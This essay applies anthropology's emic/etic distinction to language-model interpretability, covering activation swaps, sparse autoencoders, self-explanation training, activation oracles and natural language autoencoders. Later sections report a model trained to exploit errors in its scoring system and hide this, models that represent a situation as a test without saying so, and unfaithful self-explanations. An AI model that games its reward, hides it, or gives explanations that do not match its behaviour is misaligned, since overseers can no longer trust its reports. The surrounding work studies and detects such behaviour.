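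Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* uses the example of dragonflies to argue that looking at a representation's consumers doesn't always narrow its content to one candidate. Certain neurons fire when a small target moves across a dragonfly's field of view, and they steer the dragonfly towards its prey. The motor system succeeds when there is a mosquito, not merely when a certain pattern of light strikes the eye, so the pattern of light is ruled out as the content. But the mosquito is also small, nutritious and free of poison, and each of these properties helps explain why catching it was worthwhile.

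### A minimal-pair test inside the network

Researchers can find out which differences later layers respond to by swapping internal states. They record the network's state at a chosen place while it processes one input, substitute that state at the same place while it processes another input, and see how the output changes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a similar edit, which changes a model's internal representation of the word "these" from plural to singular. If later layers use that representation, the edit should make "apple" more likely than "apples".

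This closely resembles the minimal-pair test for phonemes. The researcher changes one state, keeps the rest of the run fixed, and checks how the later layers respond, rather than how a speaker does.

A single neuron is enough to show how the test sorts differences. If the neuron has reading vector $r$ and threshold $\theta$, replacing the state $x$ with $x'$ leaves its activation unchanged exactly when

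$$\text{ReLU}(r\cdot x-\theta)=\text{ReLU}(r\cdot x'-\theta).$$

Suppose $r$ is (1, 0) and $\theta$ is 1. Replacing (3, 1) with (3, 5) doesn't change the activation, because the second number has zero weight. Replacing (0.2, 1) with (0.9, 1) doesn't change it either, because 0.2 and 0.9 are both below the threshold. Replacing (3, 1) with (4, 1) raises the activation from 2 to 3. In each of the first two cases, the two states are like the two p-sounds in "paper". An instrument can distinguish them, but they produce the same activation in this neuron.

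Interpretability researchers also have far better instruments than phoneticians do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that researchers can measure a network's internal values exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point. They can therefore make a complete etic record of the activations and use swaps to find out which of the recorded differences count.

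Far fewer features may be meaningful to the model than probes suggest. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compares probes with swaps on a task in which a network judges the logical relation between two sentences. Knowing how the objects of the two sentences are related might help with this task. Probes trained on 12,800 examples could read the relation between the objects in many parts of the network, but swaps showed that it affected the answer in only a few of them.

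One kind of causal experiment is therefore a way to find emic distinctions, much as Goodenough's test for "uncle" was.

A successful swap shows that two states contrast, but not what either means. Some features may be like the phoneme /p/, which has no meaning of its own. If so, any label in words would attribute a meaning to them that they don't have.

To move from contrast to content, researchers also have to connect the state to something outside the network. *Language Models as Models of Language* sets out three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for this, and a test for each. A probe can predict the property from the state, which shows that the information is there. Removing the information makes the model worse at tasks that depend on it, which shows that the model uses it. Correcting the information makes the model better, which shows that the state had been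 wrong, an error that the correlation account could not account for. In one such experiment, researchers corrected a language model's internal encoding of whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model became more accurate at matching verbs to subjects.

Othello-GPT passes a similar test. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires that changing the information a state carries also change the related behaviour. When researchers edited the part of Othello-GPT's activations that encoded the board, its predictions of legal moves changed to match the edited board. This is much better evidence that the model represents the board than the probe alone.

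Removing information is a weaker test because other information may disappear with it. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's argument that one popular removal method can't distinguish the proposed content from a confounding one. For example, if a direction carries both "plural" and "ends in s", the damage from deleting it doesn't show which one the model was using.

This test also differs from the phoneme test because no speaker decides the result. Many swaps will change the output scores a little, so the researcher has to decide how large a change counts. That threshold is an observer's category within an otherwise emic procedure. It matters less when the researcher predicts a specific change in advance, such as "apple" overtaking "apples".

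### Harris's objection to relying on reactions

Pike's definition of emic difference almost fits the swap. He wrote that units differ emically only when they "elicit different responses from people acting within the system". A later layer that responds differently to two states would satisfy this definition, except for the word "people".

Harris thought Pike's wording was too loose because it could suggest that two events are emically different whenever people react to them differently. He had learned from the case of the children with one shoe that watching reactions in ordinary life yields only etic distinctions. By this standard, a researcher who watches how a network's output varies with its input learns nothing emic, however many examples they collect.

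In a swap, though, the researcher prepares a contrast that might never have occurred in ordinary life, to test whether one particular difference matters. Harris himself took the minimal-pair test as the model for eliciting emic distinctions. He also held that a description is emic because it concerns something in the participants' heads, and he required conversation because he saw no other way to find out what was there. Researchers have another way to find out what is inside a network, so this reason for requiring conversation is much weaker.

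Swaps can show which differences matter inside a network, but they don't provide a participant's account of why. Harris defined emic work by an actual or potential discussion between researcher and informant, and a layer can't take part in one. The Brazilian families had told him the purpose of wearing one shoe. A complete record of the children's brains would not have supplied that purpose unless someone already knew how to read it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge a similar gap for networks, whose workings remain hard to understand even though every number is available.

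### Whether one dictionary is the right one

Several analyses of kinship terms fitted equally well, and the same problem arises with feature dictionaries. Suppose that a network represents "father" as (1, 1), "mother" as (1, −1), "son" as (−1, 1) and "daughter" as (−1, −1), with generation in the first number and sex in the second. Two different dictionaries, each with four directions, can reconstruct these states exactly. The first has a direction for each generation and each sex: (1, 0) for older, (−1, 0) for younger, (0, 1) for male and (0, −1) for female. It reconstructs "father" from one unit of older and one of male, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. The second has a direction for each word, such as (0.71, 0.71) for "father". It reconstructs the same state from about 1.41 units of that direction, with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

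The SAE's usual training penalty would select the dictionary of whole words. But if the next layer reads only the first number, swapping "father" for "son" would affect it, while swapping "father" for "mother" would not. That layer distinguishes the words only by generation, and the whole-word dictionary has no entry for generation. A comment on *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* makes a similar distinction between features that researchers find by their local statistical properties and features they find by their effect on the whole computation.

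Swapping internal states between runs can also distinguish analyses that no test on the words alone could. Suppose that two networks use the four kinship words identically. The first stores generation in one location and sex in another. The second stores generation in one location and the "matching" answer in another, which is yes for "father" and "daughter" and no for "mother" and "son". A researcher runs each network on "father", but replaces the state in the second location with the state from a run on "daughter".

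| What the network stores | After the swap | Resulting word |
|---|---|---|
| Generation and sex | Older, female | mother |
| Generation and matching | Older, matching | father |

The first network then treats the word as "mother". The second network's output doesn't change, because the matching answer was already yes. A further swap with "mother" as the source would identify a network that stores sex and matching. Burling's objection to componential analysis is therefore less damaging for networks than for people, as long as the researcher knows where to make the swap. A real network may spread both components over the same neurons, so the researcher first needs a hypothesis about which directions carry which component.

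It remains unclear whether a network has a single correct dictionary. When larger SAEs split one feature into several, researchers often take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the network's true features. Williams and colleagues question that assumption. They compare the case to biology, where researchers study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the real one, and they think a way of dividing up a network should likewise be judged by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that each network has a unique ideal explanation, in terms of the structures it has learned. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This criterion rules out explanations that reach the right output through the wrong steps, but it isn't enough by itself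 to choose between two dictionaries that reconstruct the same activations equally well.

By Harris's criterion for rival emic rules, dictionaries that predict the results of swaps equally well would have an equal claim to be real, and one that predicts them badly would have a weaker claim, even if it reconstructs the activations perfectly. A feature's meaning may still depend on which part of the network uses it. One layer might respond to generation, another to sex, and a third only to the combination that identifies "father". Goodenough and Wallace had noticed the same difficulty with the members of a society. If the parts of a network differ in this way, a feature has a meaning to each part that uses it and may have no single meaning to the model as a whole.

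## Asking a model what its own features mean

Harris thought that researchers had to question people to find out what was in their heads, and that they could not question animals. A language model answers questions in English, so a researcher could ask it what one of its features means. The model's answer is one of the three candidates for "meaning to the model", but it is useful only if it depends on the feature itself.

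Simply asking a model about its own workings gives unreliable answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", then asked whether its answer would change without the hint. They chose questions so that removing the hint changed the answer about half the time, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases. Researchers have therefore trained models to answer questions about their internal states, and the training data they use affects what the answers can show.

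### Training on existing labels

Li and colleagues started from features that already had labels. They took SAE features from the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, the target model, and labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of features. They then made a copy of the target, called the explainer. They fed each feature's direction into the explainer at the point where it would normally receive a word's embedding, and asked which inputs activate that direction. If $v$ is the direction, $\ell$ its layer and $E$ the existing label, training adjusts the explainer to minimise

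$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{mean}_{v,\ell}\left[\log p(E \mid v, \ell)\right],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the explainer gives to the label. A label with a probability of 0.5 contributes about 0.69 to the average, and one with a probability of 0.9 only about 0.11. The target itself doesn't change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained copy is not explaining itself in the strictest sense.

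Li and colleagues tested the explainer on 1,550 features not seen in training. A language model judged how well each new description matched the existing label, and they converted its ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The explainer scored 76. Copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and an untrained copy of the target scored 40, even with the best of five attempts. In a second test, another model used the description to predict how strongly the feature would be active on each word of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, multiplied by 100. The explainer scored 45 and the Neuronpedia labels 43. Li and colleagues attribute this small improvement to errors in the labels.

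The answers are still input labels, and the explainer learned from outsiders what counts as a good label. If an anthropologist taught villagers to recite an ethnography of their village and then interviewed them, the villagers would repeat the ethnographer's categories. The explainer does more than recite, since it can describe unfamiliar features, but it still describes them in the terms it learned from outsiders.

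Li and colleagues also trained explainers on the results of interventions, which avoids this problem. The correct answers then describe causal effects, which an input label leaves out. In one task, the target model completes "Paris is the capital of" while part of its internal state is replaced with that from a run on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the completion changes, and to what. Training raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B got both right for swaps in its own internal state from 5 to 64 per cent. It also raised the model's accuracy at predicting how removing a hint would affect its answer from 9 to 83 per cent.

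### Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

An informant has special authority only if they know more than an attentive neighbour does. Li and colleagues' "privileged access hypothesis" is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. To test it, they trained several other models on the same labels for Llama-3.1-8B. An explainer whose activations have a different number of dimensions from the target's also needs a projection, a matrix that converts the target's directions into the explainer's format. The table gives the scores on the two tests and on a harder version of the second, which uses whole activations instead of SAE features. The margins of error are about one point or less.

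| Explainer | Match with existing label | Predicting activity of unseen features | Predicting activity from whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection trained in advance | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |

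The target does better than Qwen3-8B on every test. It also does much better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B on whole activations, which none of the explainers had seen in training. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier release from the same family, does as well as the target. Llama-3.1-70B also improves greatly when it starts with a good projection, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in reading the target's format. Li and colleagues find that explainers do better when their activations resemble the target's. The target's advantage in explaining itself may therefore come only from a shared internal format, rather than from special access to what its features mean.

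A shared format doesn't explain the results with hints, because in that task the explainer receives only words and has no activation to decode. Qwen3-8B still predicted the effect of removing the hint from its own input in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same data. But a copy of Qwen3-8B could do this without inspecting itself, by computing its own answer without the hint, which will usually match Qwen3-8B's. Llama lacks this advantage because it can only compute Llama's answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses this possibility for an earlier study by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than equally informed outsiders did.

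The advantage disappears with more varied behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from models' replies to real users' prompts and measured how edits to the prompts changed it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B Instruct to predict the effects of such edits on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

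Evidence on the other side comes from explanations that models give without special training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without it and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

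$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

An increase from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models have privileged access.

Their comparison is less strict than one between two models trained on identical data, because the outsiders could not study how the model answered other questions. An explanation can also express a model's general tendencies, which it will apply to the next patient, without describing how it reached this answer. Finally, a model that can explain its answers may not be able to explain its features.

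Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The stated principle did not predict the model's behaviour, just as the Kerala farmers' rule that every calf has a right to live did not predict what happened to their calves.

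### Reports that do not depend on the internal state

A model can also appear to report on its activations when it is using only the text it was given. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which a model read sentences with labels derived from its own activations, then predicted the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers trained only on the word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, matched or exceeded the model's accuracy. The model could therefore have predicted the labels from similarities between the sentences.

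In another experiment, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey added the direction for a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected "thought". Nothing in the text reveals the answer. When Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models, they added trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when a manipulated prompt was one of the answer options, the models could not reliably distinguish it from an injection. They may have detected only that something was unusual. Researchers have begun to study the circuits behind such reports.

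The most direct check is to change an internal state and see whether the report changes with it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report facts that the researchers could measure exactly, such as the activation of one neuron at one word, or whether an SAE feature was active there. After ordinary training, the reports agreed well with the natural values. But when the researchers altered those values, the reports often failed to follow, especially for later layers and for words far from the question. The models had learned to estimate each value from other signals that usually accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call "causal bypass".

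They fixed most of the problem by including altered values in training. With $w$ setting the balance between natural and altered cases, the new objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{altered}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}},$$

where the last term penalises changes to the model's ordinary predictions. The new reports followed the altered values much better and remained accurate on natural ones. The skill extended to other positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers that the training had left out.

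### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a tool that could answer any question about an activation. The target reads a text, and the researcher records its activations at one or more words. The oracle, which is a fine-tuned copy of the target, receives these along with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. Early in the oracle's layers, the researchers add the recorded activation $v$ to the placeholder's own state $h$, after scaling $v$ to the same length as $h$:

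$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

If $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 2), the vector added to $h$ is (0, 5) and the oracle continues from (3, 9).

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions given to the target, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets. In a third group, the oracle had to produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations. This third group needs no human labels because the answers come from the text itself.

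An oracle trained in this way might only recover the text given to the target, so Karvonen and colleagues tested it on information that was not in the text. They used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method based on internal states. In another test, models learned invented facts about 100 fictional people and were then given only a person's name. The oracles for three open models were asked about that person's favourite food, sport and so on, and were right about 14 per cent of the time, up from about 5 per cent without training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent.

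These rates show that the activations contain some of the information and that an oracle can read it, but they are far too low for anyone to trust a single answer. The oracle doesn't indicate which answers are guesses, because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty. It is also a different model from the one under investigation, so the model under investigation has still not revealed the secret word when the oracle names it. The oracle was trained to read the original Gemma's activations and then used to read those of altered versions it had not seen in training.

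### Natural language autoencoders

Questions can influence answers, with oracles as with people. When Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained oracles of their own, simply rewording the questions changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. Their main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), asks no specific question. It uses two modified copies of the target. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of a word's embedding and writes a short text $z$ about it. The reconstructor, $R$, reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error

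$$\mathcal{L} = \text{mean}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2.$$

A sparse autoencoder has much the same aim, but passes the information through a list of feature activations instead of English. To measure success, the researchers compare the error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\text{mean}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0.

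This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, and verbalisers that started as plain copies of the target wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore began with ordinary training on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. This typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4.

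In the main stage, the verbaliser writes new texts, and reinforcement learning rewards texts that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same texts. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting from its initial style. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

One example uses a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written the second line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the text, along with related words. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

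Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to detect when a model represents a situation as a test without saying so. They took 50 words from each reply and checked whether any of the NLA's texts for those words mentioned an evaluation. At least one text did in more than 5 per cent of replies for 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten sets the model itself never mentioned an evaluation. The rate rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. They see advantages over asking the model afterwards, because a model that rereads the whole conversation may draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time, and it may also answer dishonestly.

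In a third application, language-model agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the model under investigation, including what that model had learned about the errors. Some of the answer may therefore have come from the verbaliser's own weights instead of the activation.

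The texts also contain invented details. One text, for a passage about Korean history, included a historical source that the passage did not mention. General themes are right more often than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring words are right more often than isolated ones, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes. They could establish these patterns only for claims about the input text, because there was no text to check claims about the model's processing against.

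### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. They imagine an NLA writing that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that "it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, the score would be the same even if the claim about softening bad news were false or missing.

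This follows from the objective, which depends on the text only through $R(z)$. Two texts that lead to the same reconstruction have the same error, even if one is true and the other false. Componential analysis showed a similar weakness when three analyses fitted the same four kinship words.

An audit by Dingeto (2026), *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, suggests that the problem occurs in practice. A publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims in its texts with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2 per cent of the replacements noticeably lowered the score. That figure is a lower bound, because the method can miss claims that matter. In a related check, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

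Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial data, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor could use these statements much less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of codes in their NLAs, since paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. Paraphrasing also had little effect on the released NLA's score, and Dingeto concludes that this score depended on the general theme of the text.

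The developers of NLAs do not appear to have published a reply to Šekrst and Geld. The original paper had already acknowledged that the objective does not reward faithful explanations, and it supported its case studies with other methods. It also offers some evidence that truth affects the score, since deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld respond that these were all claims about the input text, and that true claims of this kind will tend to be closer to the activation anyway. They add that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although it should have fallen if the objective effectively penalised them.

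Their objection succeeds against the reconstruction score, but researchers can also test an NLA's text by using it to steer the model. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones, because its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the resulting difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but doubt that it is a belief about the reward, since it could equally be a representation of the instructions. Their doubt about the word "belief" is reasonable, but the experiment still tests a claim about what the state does, which the reconstruction score cannot do. Šekrst and Geld themselves recommend checking descriptive claims this way.

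In practice, NLAs seldom supply such claims. *Would This Change Your Answer?*, whose authors include developers of both oracles and NLAs, tested this before Šekrst and Geld published their objection. A language model had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the target's behaviour. It always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also consult an oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of two target models. The NLA's texts almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect. Similarly, Harris would still have lacked his explanation if the Brazilian families had mentioned poverty and shared shoes without connecting the two. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the causal relation may not be present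 in the activations, or that current tools may fail to bring it out.

### Testimony, translation or measurement

Šekrst and Geld compare an NLA's text with a person's remark that coriander tastes like soap. Nobody else can check the remark, but listeners accept it because people are generally reliable about how things taste to them. Verbalisers have no such record of reliability when they describe what activations do.

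The verbaliser is also a different model from the one it describes, which matters most when its description is wrong. The farmers in Kerala who told Harris that no calves starved to death may have been wrong about the calves, but their statement was still good evidence of what they thought, so an emic account can use it. If a verbaliser writes something false about an activation, the error is like a translator's. It comes from the verbaliser and is not evidence of how the target model represents anything, so an emic account cannot use it.

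Translation describes oracles and NLAs better than testimony does. An NLA resembles back-translation, in which one translator puts a text into another language and a second translator puts it back. A close match with the original shows that the translation kept enough information to recover it. But two translators who trained together may share a private convention, as Dingeto's pairs did, so a careful publisher would use a second translator who trained elsewhere. Goodenough, also an outsider, could check a proposed distinction against his informants' judgements. The nearest equivalent for an NLA is to edit the distinction in the text and see whether the target responds.

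Some of these outputs are better understood as measurements. After training on altered values, Tang and colleagues' models give readings that researchers can check against the true value. The rate at which NLA texts mention an evaluation is a cruder measurement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use it to compare conditions, and warn that a rate of 20 per cent does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. A reading of how active a feature is does not show what the feature means, just as a phonetician's record of a puff of breath does not show whether speakers use it to tell words apart.

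The untrained explanations that Mayne and colleagues collected are closest to testimony, because the same model gives both the answer and the reason, and the reason often helps others predict what the model will do next. A model's description of a feature's role would be similar testimony only if the model had not learned the description from an outside label and the description changed when researchers changed that role.

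## Features that can be read but do not control the output

Even a perfectly accurate report of a feature's activity would not show whether the model uses that activity. Researchers can read a variable, such as whether a place name is invented, if a simple function of the activations predicts it on new examples. They can use it to steer the model if pushing the activations along the direction they found changes the output as expected. In 2026 several teams found variables that they could read almost perfectly but could not use for steering.

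A toy example shows how the best direction for reading can be a poor one for steering. Suppose a network processes film reviews, and the first number in the stream is $c + n$. Here $c$ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, while $n$ reflects an irrelevant property, such as length, that varies widely in both kinds of review. The second number is $n/3$. A negative review with $n = 3$ gives (3, 1) and a positive one with $n = 0$ gives (1, 0), so the first number alone does not reliably separate positive reviews from negative ones. But the first number minus three times the second always equals $c$, so a probe with this direction, which is (0.32, −0.95) when scaled to length 1, classifies every review correctly.

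On average, positive reviews differ from negative ones only in the first number, so the difference between the two averages points along (1, 0). A push of length 1 in that direction raises the first number by 1. The same push along the probe's direction raises it by only 0.32 and moves the second number to an unusual value. If the later layers respond only to the first number, (1, 0) is therefore the better direction for steering. If they instead compute $c$ the way the probe does, the probe's direction is better. The probe's success shows that $c$ can be recovered from the activations, but not whether or how the network does so.

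### Information encoded and information used

Researchers distinguished the information a network encodes from the information it uses long before 2025. Barez and colleagues trace this distinction to work by Hewitt and Liang in 2019 and Belinkov in 2022. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found and measured how much worse the model performed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the probes' accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model needed the information.

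Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found the same problem in SAE features. They trained small transformers on artificial languages, including one of arithmetic expressions, and then trained SAEs on the transformers' activations. One feature was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression to be complete. They clamped this feature at zero and at large positive and negative values while giving the model unfinished sequences that needed one, two, four or eight more expressions. The model always produced the number required.

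A feature for adjectives, in a simplified version of English, also had no causal effect. Menon and colleagues counted every part of speech in the output, so they would have noticed if the feature had produced more nouns instead of more adjectives. Such a mismatch is possible, since Arad and colleagues' "primary" feature produced "school" rather than "primary". Menon and colleagues write that the features they identified "rarely" had a causal impact, but they tested only a handful of interpretable features, not the whole dictionary.

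### Invented places

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026) asked the small model Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model made up an answer about 70 per cent of the time. Yet from layer 5 of 26 onwards, a linear probe separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones with an AUC of 1.000. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented item scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

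The researchers then pushed the activations along several directions that separated the two groups.

| What they increased | How well it separates invented from real | Effect on questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two groups' average activations | Perfectly | Fewer refusals, more fabrication |
| Cautious opening words minus confident ones | Almost perfectly | Fabrication falls from about 70 to about 40 per cent |
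| One SAE feature, by up to 50 times | Active on 88 per cent of invented items and no real ones | No change in refusals |

The direction in the middle row did reduce fabrication, so "failed control" describes the other two rows better. The researchers built it by hand from rows of the unembedding matrix, as the average for words like "Unfortunately" minus the average for words like "The", so it raises the scores of cautious openings by construction. The direction in the top row comes from the model's activations, which makes it a better test of whether information that can be read from them can also control the output.

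Galeone and colleagues also built a direction from words that open a refusal. Its cosine with the hand-picked detecting direction is 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, and its cosine with the detecting direction built from averages is −0.06. They tested whether this angle predicts if steering will work, and rejected the idea. The two detecting directions are almost at right angles to each other, so there is no single detecting direction to measure from.

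In a contrasting case, Gemma puts a code-formatting mark around the JSON data it writes, and one direction from the unembedding matrix both detects and removes this behaviour. Although the behaviour is easy to control, a detector built from the activations is also nearly at right angles to that direction.

They also tried rotating the hand-picked detecting direction by 15 degrees towards refusal. On a new set of questions, refusals rose from 40 per cent without steering to 73 per cent with the rotated direction for obviously invented names, and from 13 to 60 per cent for plausible ones. The model mistakenly refused one of 55 real questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented items, the refusal rate was 85 per cent with the unrotated direction and 90 per cent with the rotated one, a difference of one item. Most of the gain may therefore come from the hand-picked direction itself.

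*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), a study of hallucination, found that the same variable does control the output. It used SAEs to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person or a film. Steering along them made a chat model refuse questions about familiar names and invent facts about unfamiliar ones. These directions disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt. Galeone and colleagues' SAE feature may have had no effect because it came from layer 22, by which point the model may already have moved those facts.

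Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes on the state just before the first word of the answer to predict whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly, which is a different task from detecting an invented name. The probe was more accurate than the best prediction from the question's text alone, by 7 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16 on Gemma 2 2B. Kazei also found three directions for refusal in Qwen, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, and each turned most wrong answers into the opening of a refusal. Only about a third of these openings became actual refusals, the same rate Kazei got by forcing the model to begin with those words. The directions control how the answer begins but have little influence on what follows.

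### Betting and joy

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a distinction from behavioural economics between paper and realised losses. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still on paper, such as a fall in the price of a share they have kept, than after a loss they have realised by selling. They compared 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the loss was realised, and used the average difference in activations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B as a direction. On new prompts that asked for a bet, the realised version scored higher along this direction in 81 per cent of pairs. They then steered the model along the direction on 648 such prompts. The median change in both the size of the bet and the preferred level of risk was zero at all five steering strengths. Average bets rose by 7 to 15 Swiss francs, on a scale up to 1,000, whichever way they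 steered.

This is weaker evidence of a gap than it looks, because the model may not use the variable when it bets. Walsh and Barkett pooled the unsteered bets of 25 models and did not find the human pattern. Within pairs of prompts, a larger difference along the direction did not go with a larger difference in Gemma's bets (the correlation was 0.07). If Gemma's bets don't depend on whether a loss is realised, changing only that variable should not change them. When Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma directly whether each outcome was realised or on paper, it was right 52 per cent of the time, though some of those prompts contained the instructions twice by mistake. They limit their conclusion to one layer of one model, with steering only at the last word of the prompt.

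In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked which layer to steer rather than which direction to steer in. They studied emotion in three models that accept text, sound and images. At every layer, they measured how well a probe identified the emotion and how much steering changed the emotional tone of the output. They decided in advance to count the two measures as dissociated if their correlation across layers was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart.

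Reading and steering peaked 7, 10 and 9 layers apart, so all three models met the criterion of distance. None met the criterion of correlation, with values of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.36. Layers that were easier to read therefore tended to be better for steering too. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the best layer for reading, layer 27, was a poor choice for steering. Steering peaked at layer 20, where the probe had already reached 95 per cent of its best accuracy.

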